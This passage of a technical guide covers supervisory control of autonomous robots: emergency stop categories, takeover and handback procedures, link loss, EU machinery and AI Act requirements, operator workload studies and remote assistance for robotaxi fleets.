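- Category 0: the motors lose power immediately, and the machine coasts or its mechanical brakes stop it.
- Category 1: the motors bring the machine to rest under control and then lose power.
- Category 2: the motors bring the machine to rest and keep their power.

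ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1 for them. The four commands that a supervisor needs differ as follows:

| Command | Usual category | Task list | How work continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2 | Stays, with the current task paused | The supervisor presses "resume" |
| Controlled stop | 1 | Stays, but the current task needs checking | Someone restores power, then starts the robot |
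| Emergency stop | 0 or 1 | Stays as a record, but doesn't resume by itself | Someone releases the button, then starts the robot separately |
| Cancelled mission | None | The software removes the remaining tasks | The supervisor starts a new mission |

Cancelling a mission has no category because it changes only the task list. If the software only clears the list, the arm may still finish the reach it has begun. The interface should therefore offer "stop now and cancel" and "finish this task, then cancel" as separate buttons.

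In Hector UI, an interface for rescue robots, the supervisor can pause or resume a mission, skip the current task, go back to the previous one or stop the mission. Stopping resets the mission's state. Since changing the mission requires halting it, someone who only wants to remove one inspection point may have to press "stop" and lose the record of progress. Letting people edit the task list while the mission is paused avoids this.

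The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which covers machinery safety, makes similar distinctions. After a normal stop, the machine must cut power to the motors concerned. If the work requires the motors to stay powered, the control system must monitor and maintain the stop, since a powered arm could start to move again. An emergency stop must stay engaged until someone deliberately releases it, and releasing it must only allow a restart, not trigger one.

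An emergency stop also has to work when the software fails. Fabian and von Stryk advise using Hector UI's on-screen emergency stop only in non-critical situations, because its signal travels over an ordinary network and may not arrive. The physical stops work independently of the interface and only report their state to it, so the supervisor can see which one was pressed.

Even a reliable button is slow when a distant person has to press it. If the robot moves at speed *v*, the person takes time *t* to react, the signal takes time *s* to arrive and the brakes slow the robot at a rate *a*, then:

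- stopping distance = *v* × (*t* + *s*) + *v*² / 2*a*

A robot moving at 1 m/s travels 1.55 m before it stops if the operator takes 1 second to react, the signal takes 0.3 seconds to arrive and the robot brakes at 2 m/s². Braking accounts for only 0.25 m of that, so better brakes would hardly help. Halving the speed cuts the distance to about 0.7 m, which is still too far to protect a person standing half a metre away, who depends on the robot's own sensors. EU law therefore treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them.

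### When cutting the power is dangerous

A wheeled robot on a level floor usually stays standing when its power is cut. A humanoid needs its motors to stay balanced, so a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, makes it fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. A category 1 stop can let it kneel or sit down before the power is cut. That takes a few seconds, which may be too long if its arm is already pushing against someone. In that case, the software may need to release the arm at once while the legs keep balancing.

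A robot carrying an object needs a gripper that stays closed and joints that lock when the power fails. Otherwise the object falls and the arm sags. The regulation requires that no held piece fall when the power supply or the network connection fails.

If a robot's brakes lock when it loses power in a doorway, it blocks the way out, and people may be unable to push it aside. The robot should either clear the doorway before cutting its power or have a brake release that people beside it can find and use. The same release helps if the arm has pinned someone against the bench, because locked joints would keep the person trapped.

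Under EU rules, an emergency stop must end the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and must trigger protective movements where necessary. Designers therefore have to choose a safe stop for each robot posture and load.

### Starting the robot

A start is the cheapest moment to find a fault, because nothing is moving yet. In the tool room, it could go like this:

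1. The software checks the battery, cameras, gripper and radio link, and asks someone to test the stop button. The battery must last for the whole list and the trip back to the charger.
2. The robot scans the room. The supervisor compares the outlines in the world model with a live camera picture and corrects any that don't match.
3. The software checks the task list against the corrected world model.
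4. The screen states the limits of autonomy for this job: "Will pick up tools without asking. Will ask before moving anything else. Can't see glass. If the link drops, will finish the current movement and wait."
5. The supervisor confirms that nobody is within reach of the arm, and presses "start".

The warning "Can't see glass" is useful in step 4 because it gives the supervisor something to look for on the bench. A general warning that the robot may make mistakes would be no use there.

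For step 5, EU law requires either that the operator can check from the controls that nobody is in the danger zone, or that the machine can't start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning signal before it starts, and people must have time to leave or prevent the start. Starting the machine, or restarting it after any stop, must require a deliberate action, but a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazard.

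Practice can help a supervisor start robots quickly. MARBLE, the University of Colorado's team, came third in the final of the Subterranean Challenge with two legged and two wheeled robots. According to *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*, the team's single supervisor launched each robot in 35 to 75 seconds by driving it towards the course and then letting it explore. The team had rehearsed full missions in a mine, a university building and a parking garage.

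### Taking over

During a takeover, the robot must never obey the software and the person at once. A safe sequence has five steps:

1. The supervisor presses "take over", or accepts the robot's request for help.
2. The robot reaches a state that it can hold. A walking robot finishes its step, and an arm slows down and stops.
3. The software suspends the task list and rejects further commands from the planner.
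4. The screen shows who has control and which part of the robot the controls will move.
5. The software waits until the control sticks are centred, and then lets the person drive. If someone were already pushing a stick forward at the switch, the arm would lurch.

Step 4 matters because one gamepad often controls several things. Hector UI's users had minor collisions when they thought the gamepad was controlling the arm but it was still driving the robot. The interface already changed its whole colour scheme between autonomous operation and teleoperation, and Fabian and von Stryk then gave arm control its own mode and colour scheme.

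When several people can control a robot from different positions, EU law requires that using one position disables the controls at the others, except for their stop buttons.

A supervisor who takes over can still use some of the robot's automation. In Director, the interface for MIT's humanoid, the supervisor dragged a model of the robot into the desired pose, while a translucent copy showed its actual pose, and a planner worked out the motion. The supervisor could also require the robot's centre of mass to stay above its feet, which made it possible to move a hand without having to balance the robot manually.

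### Handing control back

A handback is riskier than it looks, because the person has just changed the world without the software planning any of it. Before autonomy resumes, the software and the supervisor need to recheck everything that the manual work may have altered:

| What may have changed | Check before resuming | Tool-room example |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's own position | Match a new scan to the map | The supervisor drove the robot round the bench |
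| Objects | Scan again and confirm the poses | The arm pushed the wrench aside |
| The gripper's contents | Check with a camera or force sensor | The gripper still holds the screwdriver |
| Tasks done by hand | Mark them as done and check the next preconditions | The drill is already on its shelf |
| Old plans and approvals | Discard them | The approved path starts from the arm's old position |
| Settings for manual control | Switch them off | The gripper's force limit is still higher than usual |
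| Standing limits | Restore any that the supervisor lifted | The doorway is off limits again |

The supervisor then chooses the task to resume from and presses "start", as after any other stop. Having the robot move slowly at first gives people time to notice anything the checks missed.

MIT's robot fell while getting out of the car because the throttle controller had been left on. Operators drove the car by teleoperation, one using a slider for the throttle and another using a video-game steering wheel, while getting out was almost fully automatic. The throttle controller should have been switched off at the handover from teleoperation to the automatic exit.

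Marion and colleagues wanted supervisors who took over to be able to return control at many points in a task, without having to finish it by hand. But each return point needs its own list of preconditions, because the robot may arrive there in a state that the automatic sequence would never have produced.

### When the link drops

A robot's response to losing contact should depend on who was controlling it. If a person was driving, the robot should stop and hold a stable posture, because nobody is steering it any more. EU law requires remote-controlled machinery to stop automatically if it does not receive a validation signal, a regular message confirming that the link works, within a specified time. If the robot was working by itself, it can usually finish a short movement before stopping. MIT's humanoid was able to complete its walk after losing contact because all the software needed to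 control it ran on board. The team could also restart Director, the operator interface, after a crash without interrupting the robot's walk.

Waiting for contact would defeat the purpose of underground exploration, so MARBLE's robots kept exploring without it and later drove back into range to deliver their maps and findings. The supervisor could set how long a robot might explore before it had to report. With such a limit, the supervisor also knows when a robot's silence is cause for concern.

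A robot that stops when it loses its link needs a limit on how long it waits for a message. MARBLE's robots sent a short status message about once a second. If 1% of messages sent at that interval went missing at random, a robot that stopped after two missing messages in a row would stop unnecessarily about once every three hours. Waiting for three would reduce this to about once in 280 hours, but a robot moving at 0.5 m/s would travel another half metre before stopping. Real losses come in bursts, for example when the robot passes behind a wall, so unnecessary stops will be more frequent than these estimates.

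Reconnecting can also be dangerous. If the network stored a "drive forward" command during the gap, the robot must not carry it out ten seconds later. Movement commands should expire within a fraction of a second, but stop commands should never expire. Under the EU rules, losing or regaining a connection must not make a machine start unexpectedly or prevent it from carrying out a stop command it has already received.

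### How often people stepped in at the Robotics Challenge

Marion and colleagues counted the interruptions and motion plans for each task at the 2015 finals. Each cell below gives the first day and then the second, with a dash for a task that the team skipped:

| Task | Interruptions | Automatic plans | Teleoperated plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting out of the car | 1, 0 | 6, 9 | 0, 0 |
| Door | 1, 0 | 4, 9 | 6, 0 |
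| Valve | 0, 0 | 9, 9 | 0, 0 |
| Drill | –, 1 | –, 19 | –, 11 |
| Surprise task | 0, – | 4, – | 12, – |
| Rough terrain | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Stairs | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Total | 2, 2 | 28, 51 | 18, 11 |

Driving had no plans or interruptions because the drivers' commands went straight to the joints. For everything else, the software produced 79 of the 108 plans, or 73%. Counting only the four interruptions understates the manual work, because the team teleoperated the first day's surprise task, pressing a lever, from the start. That task took 12 teleoperated plans and had no interruptions.

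People, not software, detected all four failures, but the team had already turned most foreseeable failures into questions, so this doesn't show that people are better detectors in general. Marion and colleagues preferred questions to alarms because reading and understanding an alarm takes attention. The count also leaves out any failure that neither people nor software noticed in time to pause the sequence.

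Noticing a failure wasn't always enough to prevent a fall, as when the robot fell from the car. On the second day, though, the supervisor saw a foot clip a block on the rough terrain and ordered a recovery step, which steadied the robot. The supervisor then placed two footsteps by hand and resumed the automatic sequence. An emergency stop that cut the power would have made the robot fall, so a walking robot needs a "recover balance" command as well as a stop button.

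The two buttons could not prevent every failure. After the second day's drill task, the robot twisted to drop the drill, and its pelvis turned through 180 degrees. The software read the angle as −180 degrees, the controller became unstable and the robot fell. Extensive randomised testing had missed the error.

### MARBLE's interventions

The MARBLE team published a timeline of its hour in the Subterranean Challenge final. Apart from the launches, the supervisor took over five times:

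| Start (minutes:seconds) | Robot | Purpose | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3:02 | Legged robot 1 | Enter a narrow cave corridor | 4 min | Success, two points |
| 21:54 | Legged robot 2 | Get through fog in a tunnel | 9 min 58 s | Success, six points |
| 35:04 | Wheeled robot 1 | Keep it from leaving the course | 24 s | Success, no points |
| 39:24 | Legged robot 1 | Walk down stairs | 3 min 20 s | Failure |
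| 49:40 | Wheeled robot 2 | Keep it from leaving the course | 21 s | Success, no points |

The points come from the team's written account. The team's table swaps the first two scores, but either way these two takeovers led to 8 of its 18 points. The five takeovers lasted about 18 minutes in total, or 30% of the hour. The supervisor could spend ten minutes on one robot in the fog only because the others worked alone.

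The fog takeover is a good example of when a supervisor should step in. The robot couldn't plan a path through the fog, but the supervisor could find a way using compressed camera pictures, which arrived about once a second. Once through, the robot went back to exploring by itself and found the six objects. It isn't clear how many of the points for those objects were a net gain, because the robot would have explored somewhere else in the meantime. At the start of one takeover, apparently this one, it had already planned a route to another unexplored area.

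On the stairs, the supervisor spent more than three minutes on an attempt that failed because the connection kept dropping. An interface could test the connection first and warn the supervisor if it is too weak for teleoperation. If the robot can do the manoeuvre by itself once someone has chosen the spot, a single command would also depend much less on the connection than continuous driving would.

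The two shortest takeovers were precautions. The planner already treated the area outside the course as explored, so the robots should have turned back anyway. The supervisor spent only 45 seconds making sure they did. If the interface had shown each robot's next destination and the reason for it, the supervisor might not have needed to take over.

### Does it help to step in early?

MARBLE's supervisor knew the robots well. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, tested people with less experience. They recruited 27 people at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and at Monash University: 11 novices, 11 with intermediate experience and 5 experienced users.

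Each person watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. The robot's behaviour was prerecorded, so everyone saw the same thing until they intervened. Each tunnel included one planned failure, such as the robot getting stuck in a narrow passage or at a dead end. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to go to. This ended the session, and the researchers later continued the simulation to see how much area the robot would have covered.

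Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups, reacting to obvious signs such as a robot that had stopped near a wall. Experienced users gave the robot more time to free itself, though one of them later suspected they had still been too impatient. The timing alone doesn't show whether early intervention reflects low trust in the robot.

The robot covered significantly more area after help from experienced or intermediate users than it did alone or with a novice's help. Novices' help made no significant difference compared with leaving the robot alone, and some of their interventions reduced the area covered. In the first tunnel, novices and intermediate users steered the robot into the narrow passage that was about to cause a failure, while experienced users pointed it away.

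In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with anyone's help. It made its mistake late, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one, and only a few people noticed. A robot that keeps moving in the wrong direction gives the supervisor less warning than one that is stuck.

Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their skill. On a scale from 1 to 10, novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 on average, experienced users at 6.8 and intermediate users at 4.2, though only 19 of the 27 participants answered. Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask for help explicitly.

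Novices intervened earlier but also chose different waypoints, and the experiment didn't vary timing and placement separately, so the results don't show that intervening early made novices do worse. Each run allowed only one intervention, so nobody could correct a bad waypoint, and a novice who stepped in early couldn't step in again when the real failure came. In normal use, an early nudge might do little harm. Five experienced users are too few to represent experts in general, and some had used this simulator for years, so their advantage may have come from familiarity with this robot.

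The statistics are also a reason for caution, because the analysis appears to treat each person's four runs as if different people had done them, which makes differences look more certain than they are. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the small expert group, the single intervention and the limits of simulated tunnels, and they plan field trials with repeated interventions.

An interface can show how long the robot has been stuck and what it is trying next, so that a new user doesn't have to guess whether it will recover. The interface can also preview where a waypoint will lead before the robot sets off.

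Early takeovers cause a further problem if the robot learns from them. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a person watches a robot arm and takes over by teleoperation when it is about to fail. The software then retrains the robot, giving a high weight to the person's corrections and a low weight to the robot's actions just before each takeover. The system beat earlier methods on two simulated and two real tasks. But if a nervous supervisor takes over while the robot is doing well, the retraining will give a low weight to good actions.

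### What EU law requires

The European Union's machinery regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It doesn't cover machines built for temporary use in research laboratories or for the military or police. It defines a supervisor as the person responsible for supervising autonomous mobile machinery, meaning mobile machines with a mode in which they ensure essential safety functions without constant human interaction.

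Where relevant, such a machine must have a "supervisory function" for its autonomous mode:

- The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of how the machine is operating and moving, and whether its position is safe.
- The function must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that require intervention, including ones that are about to arise.
- It may only let the supervisor start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state.
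- It may allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working.
- If the function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

The third rule is narrow, and its list doesn't include correcting a drill's pose, reordering tasks or ordinary teleoperation. A cautious designer would keep the legally defined function separate from the rest of the interface and assess teleoperation under the rules for remote control. It is uncertain how authorities will treat a screen that combines them, because the provision doesn't apply yet. It is also unclear how the last rule applies to robots that work out of radio contact, since it doesn't specify how long a gap may last before the function counts as inactive.

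The machine must also perform its safety functions by itself, even while following a supervisor's order, so a remote "start" can't override a sensor that has detected a person in the way. A separate rule on ergonomics requires machines with varying levels of autonomy, where relevant, to communicate what they will do and why.

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, people overseeing an AI system classed as high-risk must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, and override its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

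For machinery, these requirements will come through the machinery regulation. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, amended the AI Act by moving machinery to the part for products whose AI requirements come through their own sector's law. The European Commission must now add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from a French organisation that follows occupational risks, describes the machinery regulation as the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

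Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to AI systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as some in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of certain other regulated products. A team building a robot for sale in 2027 has to meet the rules on stopping and supervision first. It would be wise to design for Article 14 as well, because adding a safe stop or a clear statement of limits to a finished robot usually costs more than including it from the start.

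## Keeping the supervisor's workload within limits, with one robot or several

Taking over, approving a grasp and correcting a pose all use the supervisor's time, and the demand grows with every robot.

A supervisor doesn't have to steer the arm or line up its gripper by hand, but does have to watch for failures, interrupt one job when another robot needs an answer, and then work out what that robot was doing. Suppose the tool-room supervisor is correcting the wrench's pose when a second robot requests approval to move a jar. Answering takes five seconds, but first the supervisor has to find the jar in the camera picture and recall why the robot needs to move it. Afterwards, they have to resume correcting the wrench's pose where they left off.

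Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, call this recovery of context "cognitive reorientation". They couldn't measure it separately, because a log of mouse clicks shows when a person turned to a drone but not when that person understood its situation. They also cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time.

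Too little work also does harm. Situation awareness can fall under a heavy workload because tasks compete for attention, and under a light one because people become bored and complacent. A bored supervisor may leave a stuck robot standing for minutes. A designer therefore can't just aim for the lowest possible workload score, but Cummings and Mitchell give no lower limit to match the 70% upper limit.

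### A look and a button press instead of a joystick

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring*, measured how much work disappears when a person only chooses the target. Sixteen people aged 21 to 29 wore a virtual reality headset and used a simulated rover arm, under lunar gravity, to move rocks from the ground to a platform. In one mode, they steered the gripper all the way with a joystick. The other mode worked as follows:

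1. The person looks at a rock. The headset tracks their eyes, and the software highlights the rock they are looking at.
2. The person presses a button to confirm. The arm then grasps the rock and lifts it.
3. The person looks at a spot on the platform and presses the button again. The arm carries the rock there and releases it 5 cm above the surface.

The button is necessary because people look at many things they don't want to pick up. As with a filtered menu, a person can select only rocks while the gripper is empty, and only places on the platform while the gripper is holding a rock.

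Each person completed 12 trials with three rocks each. In half the trials, a rock could go anywhere on a 30 cm square platform. In the other half, it had to go in a 10 cm square, although the rocks were 5 to 10 cm across.

| Measure | Joystick | Gaze and button |
|---|---|---|
| Time per rock | 47.65 s | 18.43 s |
| Part of that time spent grasping | 27.8 s | 6.6 s |
| Part of that time spent placing | 19.9 s | 11.8 s |
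| Raw workload score (NASA-TLX) | 32.54 | 18.26 |
| Average error, whole platform | 7.50 cm | 6.29 cm |
| Average error, small square | 2.43 cm | 4.12 cm |
| Rocks placed in the small square | 135 of 144 | 126 of 144 |

Choosing by gaze was faster than using the joystick in every condition, and nearly three quarters of the time saved came from grasping. When the target was the whole platform, every rock landed on it in both modes. When the target was the small square, the joystick was significantly more accurate because people could keep correcting the arm until they let go. In gaze mode, the target was not corrected after the button press. The experimenters accepted an eye-tracking error of up to 1°, which shifts the target by up to about 1.7 cm at 1 m. A slight majority preferred the joystick for this task.

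When a miss is easy to repair, gaze is the better choice despite its lower accuracy. For the small square, placing a rock took roughly 52 seconds by joystick and 19 by gaze. If the person then moved every misplaced rock by joystick, at 52 seconds each, the average would be about 26 seconds per rock with gaze and 55 with the joystick. For a fragile sample, or a plug that has to fit a socket, He and colleagues suggest choosing the target by gaze and leaving the final alignment to manual control or to the robot's own cameras and force sensors.

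In two thirds of the trials, people also had to respond to spoken alerts every 8 to 15 seconds. In the harder version, they had to tell "temperature high" from "oxygen low" and press the matching button. When rocks could go anywhere on the platform, these harder alerts slowed joystick users by 20.2% on average and gaze users by 7.1%. For the small square, the slowdowns were 2.7% and 1.2%. Across all conditions, the alerts slowed people significantly less in the gaze mode than in the joystick mode, and people's accuracy and speed in responding to the alerts did not differ detectably between the modes.

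People using the joystick spent 32% of the time looking at the gripper and 20% looking at the platform. With gaze selection, they spent 8% looking at the gripper and 39% looking at the platform, so they paid more attention to where the rock would end up than to the arm's movement.

The exact time saving is uncertain because timing started at different points. With the joystick, it started when the person first moved the arm, so it left out any time spent choosing a rock. In the gaze mode, it started when the arm reached its waiting position, so it included the choice but left out the automatic movement to that position. People rated their workload only once for each mode, at the end and from memory. The simulator also supplied the exact position of every rock, which a real robot would have to estimate. Nobody tried the automatic arm with a mouse or touchscreen, so it is unclear how much of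 the benefit came from gaze and how much from automation.

### When the robot often fails

A robot that keeps needing help could use up the time that automation saves. White, Bisland and colleagues (2020), in *Design of a High-level Teleoperation Interface*, tested this with 25 people, nearly all with a technical background. The participants had a humanoid robot stack three cups in a pyramid. They did this both with a gamepad that controlled the robot's movements directly and with an on-screen interface, where they selected a cup in the camera image and told the robot to pick it up or put it down. When the robot worked as intended, people finished significantly faster with the on-screen interface and rated their workload lower on all six scales of the NASA Task Load Index.

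The researchers then introduced position errors into 15%, 30% or 45% of the robot's attempts to pick up a cup. Software tracked a printed marker on each cup. If the cup didn't rise with the gripper, a window made recovery easy by offering three buttons: "try again", "cancel", and "continue" for false alarms. In a pilot study, this check had caught more than 95% of failed grasps, but up to 30% of its alarms were false because something blocked the camera's view of the marker.

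The task took longer as errors became more frequent, but perceived workload hardly changed. The only significant difference was in frustration, which was higher with 45% errors than with 15%. At the highest error rate, only one person switched to preferring the gamepad.

These results are encouraging for a designer who knows which failures to expect, but the failures in this test were few and easy to fix. If 45% of attempts fail, the robot needs about 1.8 attempts per cup (1 / 0.55), or roughly two and a half extra attempts for three cups. At 15%, it needs about half an extra attempt. So even in the worst condition, people only had to press "try again" two or three times. Everyone had the recovery window, so we can't tell from this experiment how much it helped. A failure that the software doesn't recognise would take far more work.

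White and colleagues also asked people to compare the two interfaces on nine qualities, such as ease of learning and efficiency. The on-screen interface had its weakest result on engagement. This is a small sign of the boredom problem, since an interface that removes most of the effort can also make it harder to stay attentive.

### How many robots one person can handle

A robot that works alone most of the time leaves its supervisor free to look after other robots. A robot's neglect time is how long it can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Its interaction time is how long the supervisor then needs to restore its performance.

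Suppose these are 120 and 30 seconds. While the first robot works alone for 120 seconds, the supervisor can attend to four others for 30 seconds each, and then the first one needs attention again. One person can therefore handle five robots:

- fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 120 / 30 + 1 = 5

This assumes that the robots need help in perfect rotation and that the supervisor always turns to the next one instantly. In practice, two robots may need help at once, or one may stop without anyone noticing. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add the waiting time to the interaction time. With an average wait of 30 seconds, the result drops to three robots:

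- fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1 = 120 / (30 + 30) + 1 = 3

They applied both formulas to their experiment with four simulated drones and four displays. In the busier sessions, including waiting time lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The 36% drop was for the group with automatic firing, so approval by exception removed most of the routine work but not the waiting. In the example with five robots, a 36% drop corresponds to waits of about 25 seconds, and a 67% drop to about two and a half minutes.

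Most of the waiting time (63% in the calmer sessions and 72% in the busier ones) came from problems that people apparently hadn't noticed. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in a queue. An alert that makes a stuck robot obvious would therefore probably help more than controls that are quicker to use.

The group that received scheduling recommendations also had long queues, mostly late in the busier sessions, when several difficult changes of plan arose at the same time. According to the revised formula, its members couldn't effectively control even the four drones they had.

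These percentages may be inaccurate for reasons beyond the small number of users. The software counted a problem as unnoticed whenever a drone needed help and the person wasn't doing anything else, so it could count someone who was silently thinking as unaware. The formula also counts some time twice, because while one robot waits in a queue, the supervisor is working on another, and that work is already part of the interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a person can control. Waiting time also grows with the number of robots, so a designer has to measure it with a fleet of the planned size.

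### How requests fill the supervisor's time

Requests for approval add up in the same way. If five robots each ask for approval every two minutes and each answer takes 20 seconds, the requests take 5 × 20 / 120, or 83%, of the supervisor's time, well above the 70% at which performance suffers. With four robots, they would take 67%.

Each of these robots works alone for 100 seconds between 20-second interactions, so the simple fan-out formula gives a maximum of six robots (100 / 20 + 1 = 6). Six robots would take up 100% of the supervisor's time, as the number from this formula always does. In the earlier example, with a neglect time of 120 seconds and an interaction time of 30 seconds, applying the 70% limit reduces the maximum from five robots to three, even before accounting for any waiting.

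A nearly full schedule also produces long queues, because requests don't arrive in turn. If they arrive at random, *u* is the share of time the supervisor is busy and *s* is the time each answer takes, a standard queueing formula gives:

- average wait = *u* × *s* / (2 × (1 − *u*))

| Robots | Supervisor's time taken | Average wait before an answer begins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10 s |
| 4 | 67% | 20 s |
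| 5 | 83% | 50 s |
| 6 | 100% | Keeps growing |

The fifth robot adds more to the average wait than the third and fourth combined. The formula assumes that robots keep making requests at the same rate while they wait, for example because they have other work to do. If they stop instead, they make fewer requests and the queue is shorter, but the robots stand idle.

Having to recall what each robot was doing can be enough to overload the supervisor. If this takes five seconds, each request takes 25 seconds, and five robots need 104% of the supervisor's time. This is another reason to show that context on the approval screen.

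### Fewer requests, in a better order

During the final of the Subterranean Challenge, reports piled up for the supervisor of the winning team, CERBERUS. One robot sent 30 reports of carbon dioxide between minutes 10 and 15. The organisers had specified 3,000 parts per million for the gas leaks, but the team had set its alarm to 1,500 so that robots would detect a leak from further away. As the robot approached the leak, the software kept refining its estimate of the leak's position and sent each new estimate as another report. The reports joined a list in order of arrival, and the supervisor had to work through them while directing the robots. The team scored no points between minutes 15 and 33. Later, another robot sent 11 gas reports in five minutes.

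Batching would have prevented most of this by showing one entry per suspected leak and updating it with each new estimate. The supervisor would then have had one decision to make instead of 30, which take ten minutes at 20 seconds each. Prioritizing reports would also have helped, because a clear picture of a backpack could have moved ahead of another gas reading from the same spot. Tranzatto and colleagues attribute the gap to the combination of reports and robot control, so the number of points either remedy would have saved cannot be determined.

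The team deliberately spread out some of the work. It let each robot explore out of contact for 5 to 13 minutes before returning with its findings, then gave it a new task. Tranzatto and colleagues believe these short missions worked better than long ones that would have brought every robot back near the end, although they gave the supervisor slightly more work. In the last seven minutes, the supervisor stopped sending robots to explore and only decided which of the stored reports to submit. An interface can help spread out the work by letting the supervisor set aside requests that aren't urgent.

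One correction can sometimes replace many, as with a miscalibrated camera. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues, 2021), which covers MARBLE's work in the earlier rounds, reports that the team scored 17 objects in the tunnel round. The robots had first reported 8 of these in the wrong place, and the supervisor had to adjust each location. All eight errors arose because a robot misjudged its orientation when it aligned its map with the course at the entrance. If the supervisor could rotate a robot's whole map, all of that robot's reports would move to the right place at once.

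MARBLE also found that requests can queue before they reach the supervisor. Map transfers of several megabytes held up object reports of less than a kilobyte. The team wrote network software that sends urgent messages first, and in later tests the reports arrived almost instantly.

As MARBLE's fleet grew, its supervisor's workload increased substantially. The team gave each robot its own window and added a main window that showed all of them on a shared map. Ohradzansky and colleagues say these changes drastically reduced the workload, but they report no measurements. The team had originally planned for very little human interaction, but added joystick control after finding that it was sometimes the only way to recover a robot. The supervisor needs time for such rescues, which is another reason not to fill the schedule with routine approvals.

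### Adding a second supervisor

A second person can take half the requests, but the two then have to coordinate. Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, tested eight pairs of people in a simulated nuclear power plant. One person flew a radiation-detecting drone, and the other drove a ground robot with an arm. Together they had to find and shut off a radiation source, then bring a rescue dummy to safety. Each pair worked in three arrangements: in the same room with a shared display, in separate places with the same display, and in the same room with separate displays showing only their own robot's view.

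| Measure | Together, shared display | Apart, shared display | Together, individual displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission time | 292.8 s | 351.6 s | 385.1 s |
| Collisions per trial | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Delay at each handoff | 6.6 s | 11.8 s | 17.3 s |
| Correct answers about the situation | 91.1% | 80.0% | 69.3% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 38.2 | 57.7 | 42.0 |
| Words spoken per trial | 158 | 250 | 299 |

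Separating the two people significantly raised their workload. Removing their shared display did not raise it significantly, but it made them slower and less aware of the situation. They probably compensated by talking, since they used nearly twice as many words. Two supervisors should therefore share a display, and sit together if possible.

Kenan and colleagues studied teleoperation, with each person driving one robot by hand, so the results may not carry over to people who supervise autonomous robots. Nobody did the whole job alone, so the experiment can't show whether a second person is worth having. The shared display also showed views from three fixed cameras in the building, which the individual displays lacked, and some of its advantage may have come from these views.

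Two supervisors can each take their own robots, or they can answer requests from a common queue. Suppose each has five of the robots from the earlier example. A common queue cuts the average wait from 50 seconds to about 23, because neither supervisor sits idle while requests pile up for the other. But the supervisor who answers may know nothing about the robot that sent the request. If this adds five seconds per request, both supervisors are overloaded again. A common queue therefore suits requests that someone new to the robot can answer from a single picture, while a robot in the middle of a long repair should keep the same supervisor.

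### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Companies that run driverless vehicles use shared queues on a large scale. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, replied that its staff can give a truck information or advice but can't drive it. If nobody answers its request, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

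Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The agents don't watch the vehicles continuously. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, a car sends a request for help when it meets an ambiguous situation, and software passes the request to an available agent certified for that type of question. The agent usually answers within seconds and returns to the pool. Waymo adds that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent replies. A specialised team in the United States handles collisions and other complex events.

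The figure of 43 is not the number of cars one person can supervise, because some of the fleet is presumably parked or charging at any given time. Waymo declined to publish its actual ratio of staff to vehicles, calling it confidential. The figure is also weak evidence of how independent the cars are. If all the cars were on the road and agents were busy 70% of the time, each car could use 20 seconds of an agent's time about every 20 minutes, or five seconds about every five minutes. Only the number of requests could show which is closer to the truth, and *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

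Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles. By early 2026, this share had fallen to about 6% because the cars had become better at avoiding such obstacles. This suggests that engineers can use a log of requests to choose which skill to improve next. But these percentages don't show whether the total number of requests fell.

Zoox manages workload most directly, by monitoring in real time how busy its remote staff are. When the load is too high, it brings in more staff, transfers sessions to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. A warehouse or a search team could limit the load in a similar way by having robots finish their current task and wait whenever the supervisor has been busy for more than 70% of the last ten minutes. Tesla's letter describes a queue in which software assigns each request, so agents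 can't connect to a car at will. As a last resort, its agents can drive a car directly at up to 10 miles per hour, which takes one person's full attention.

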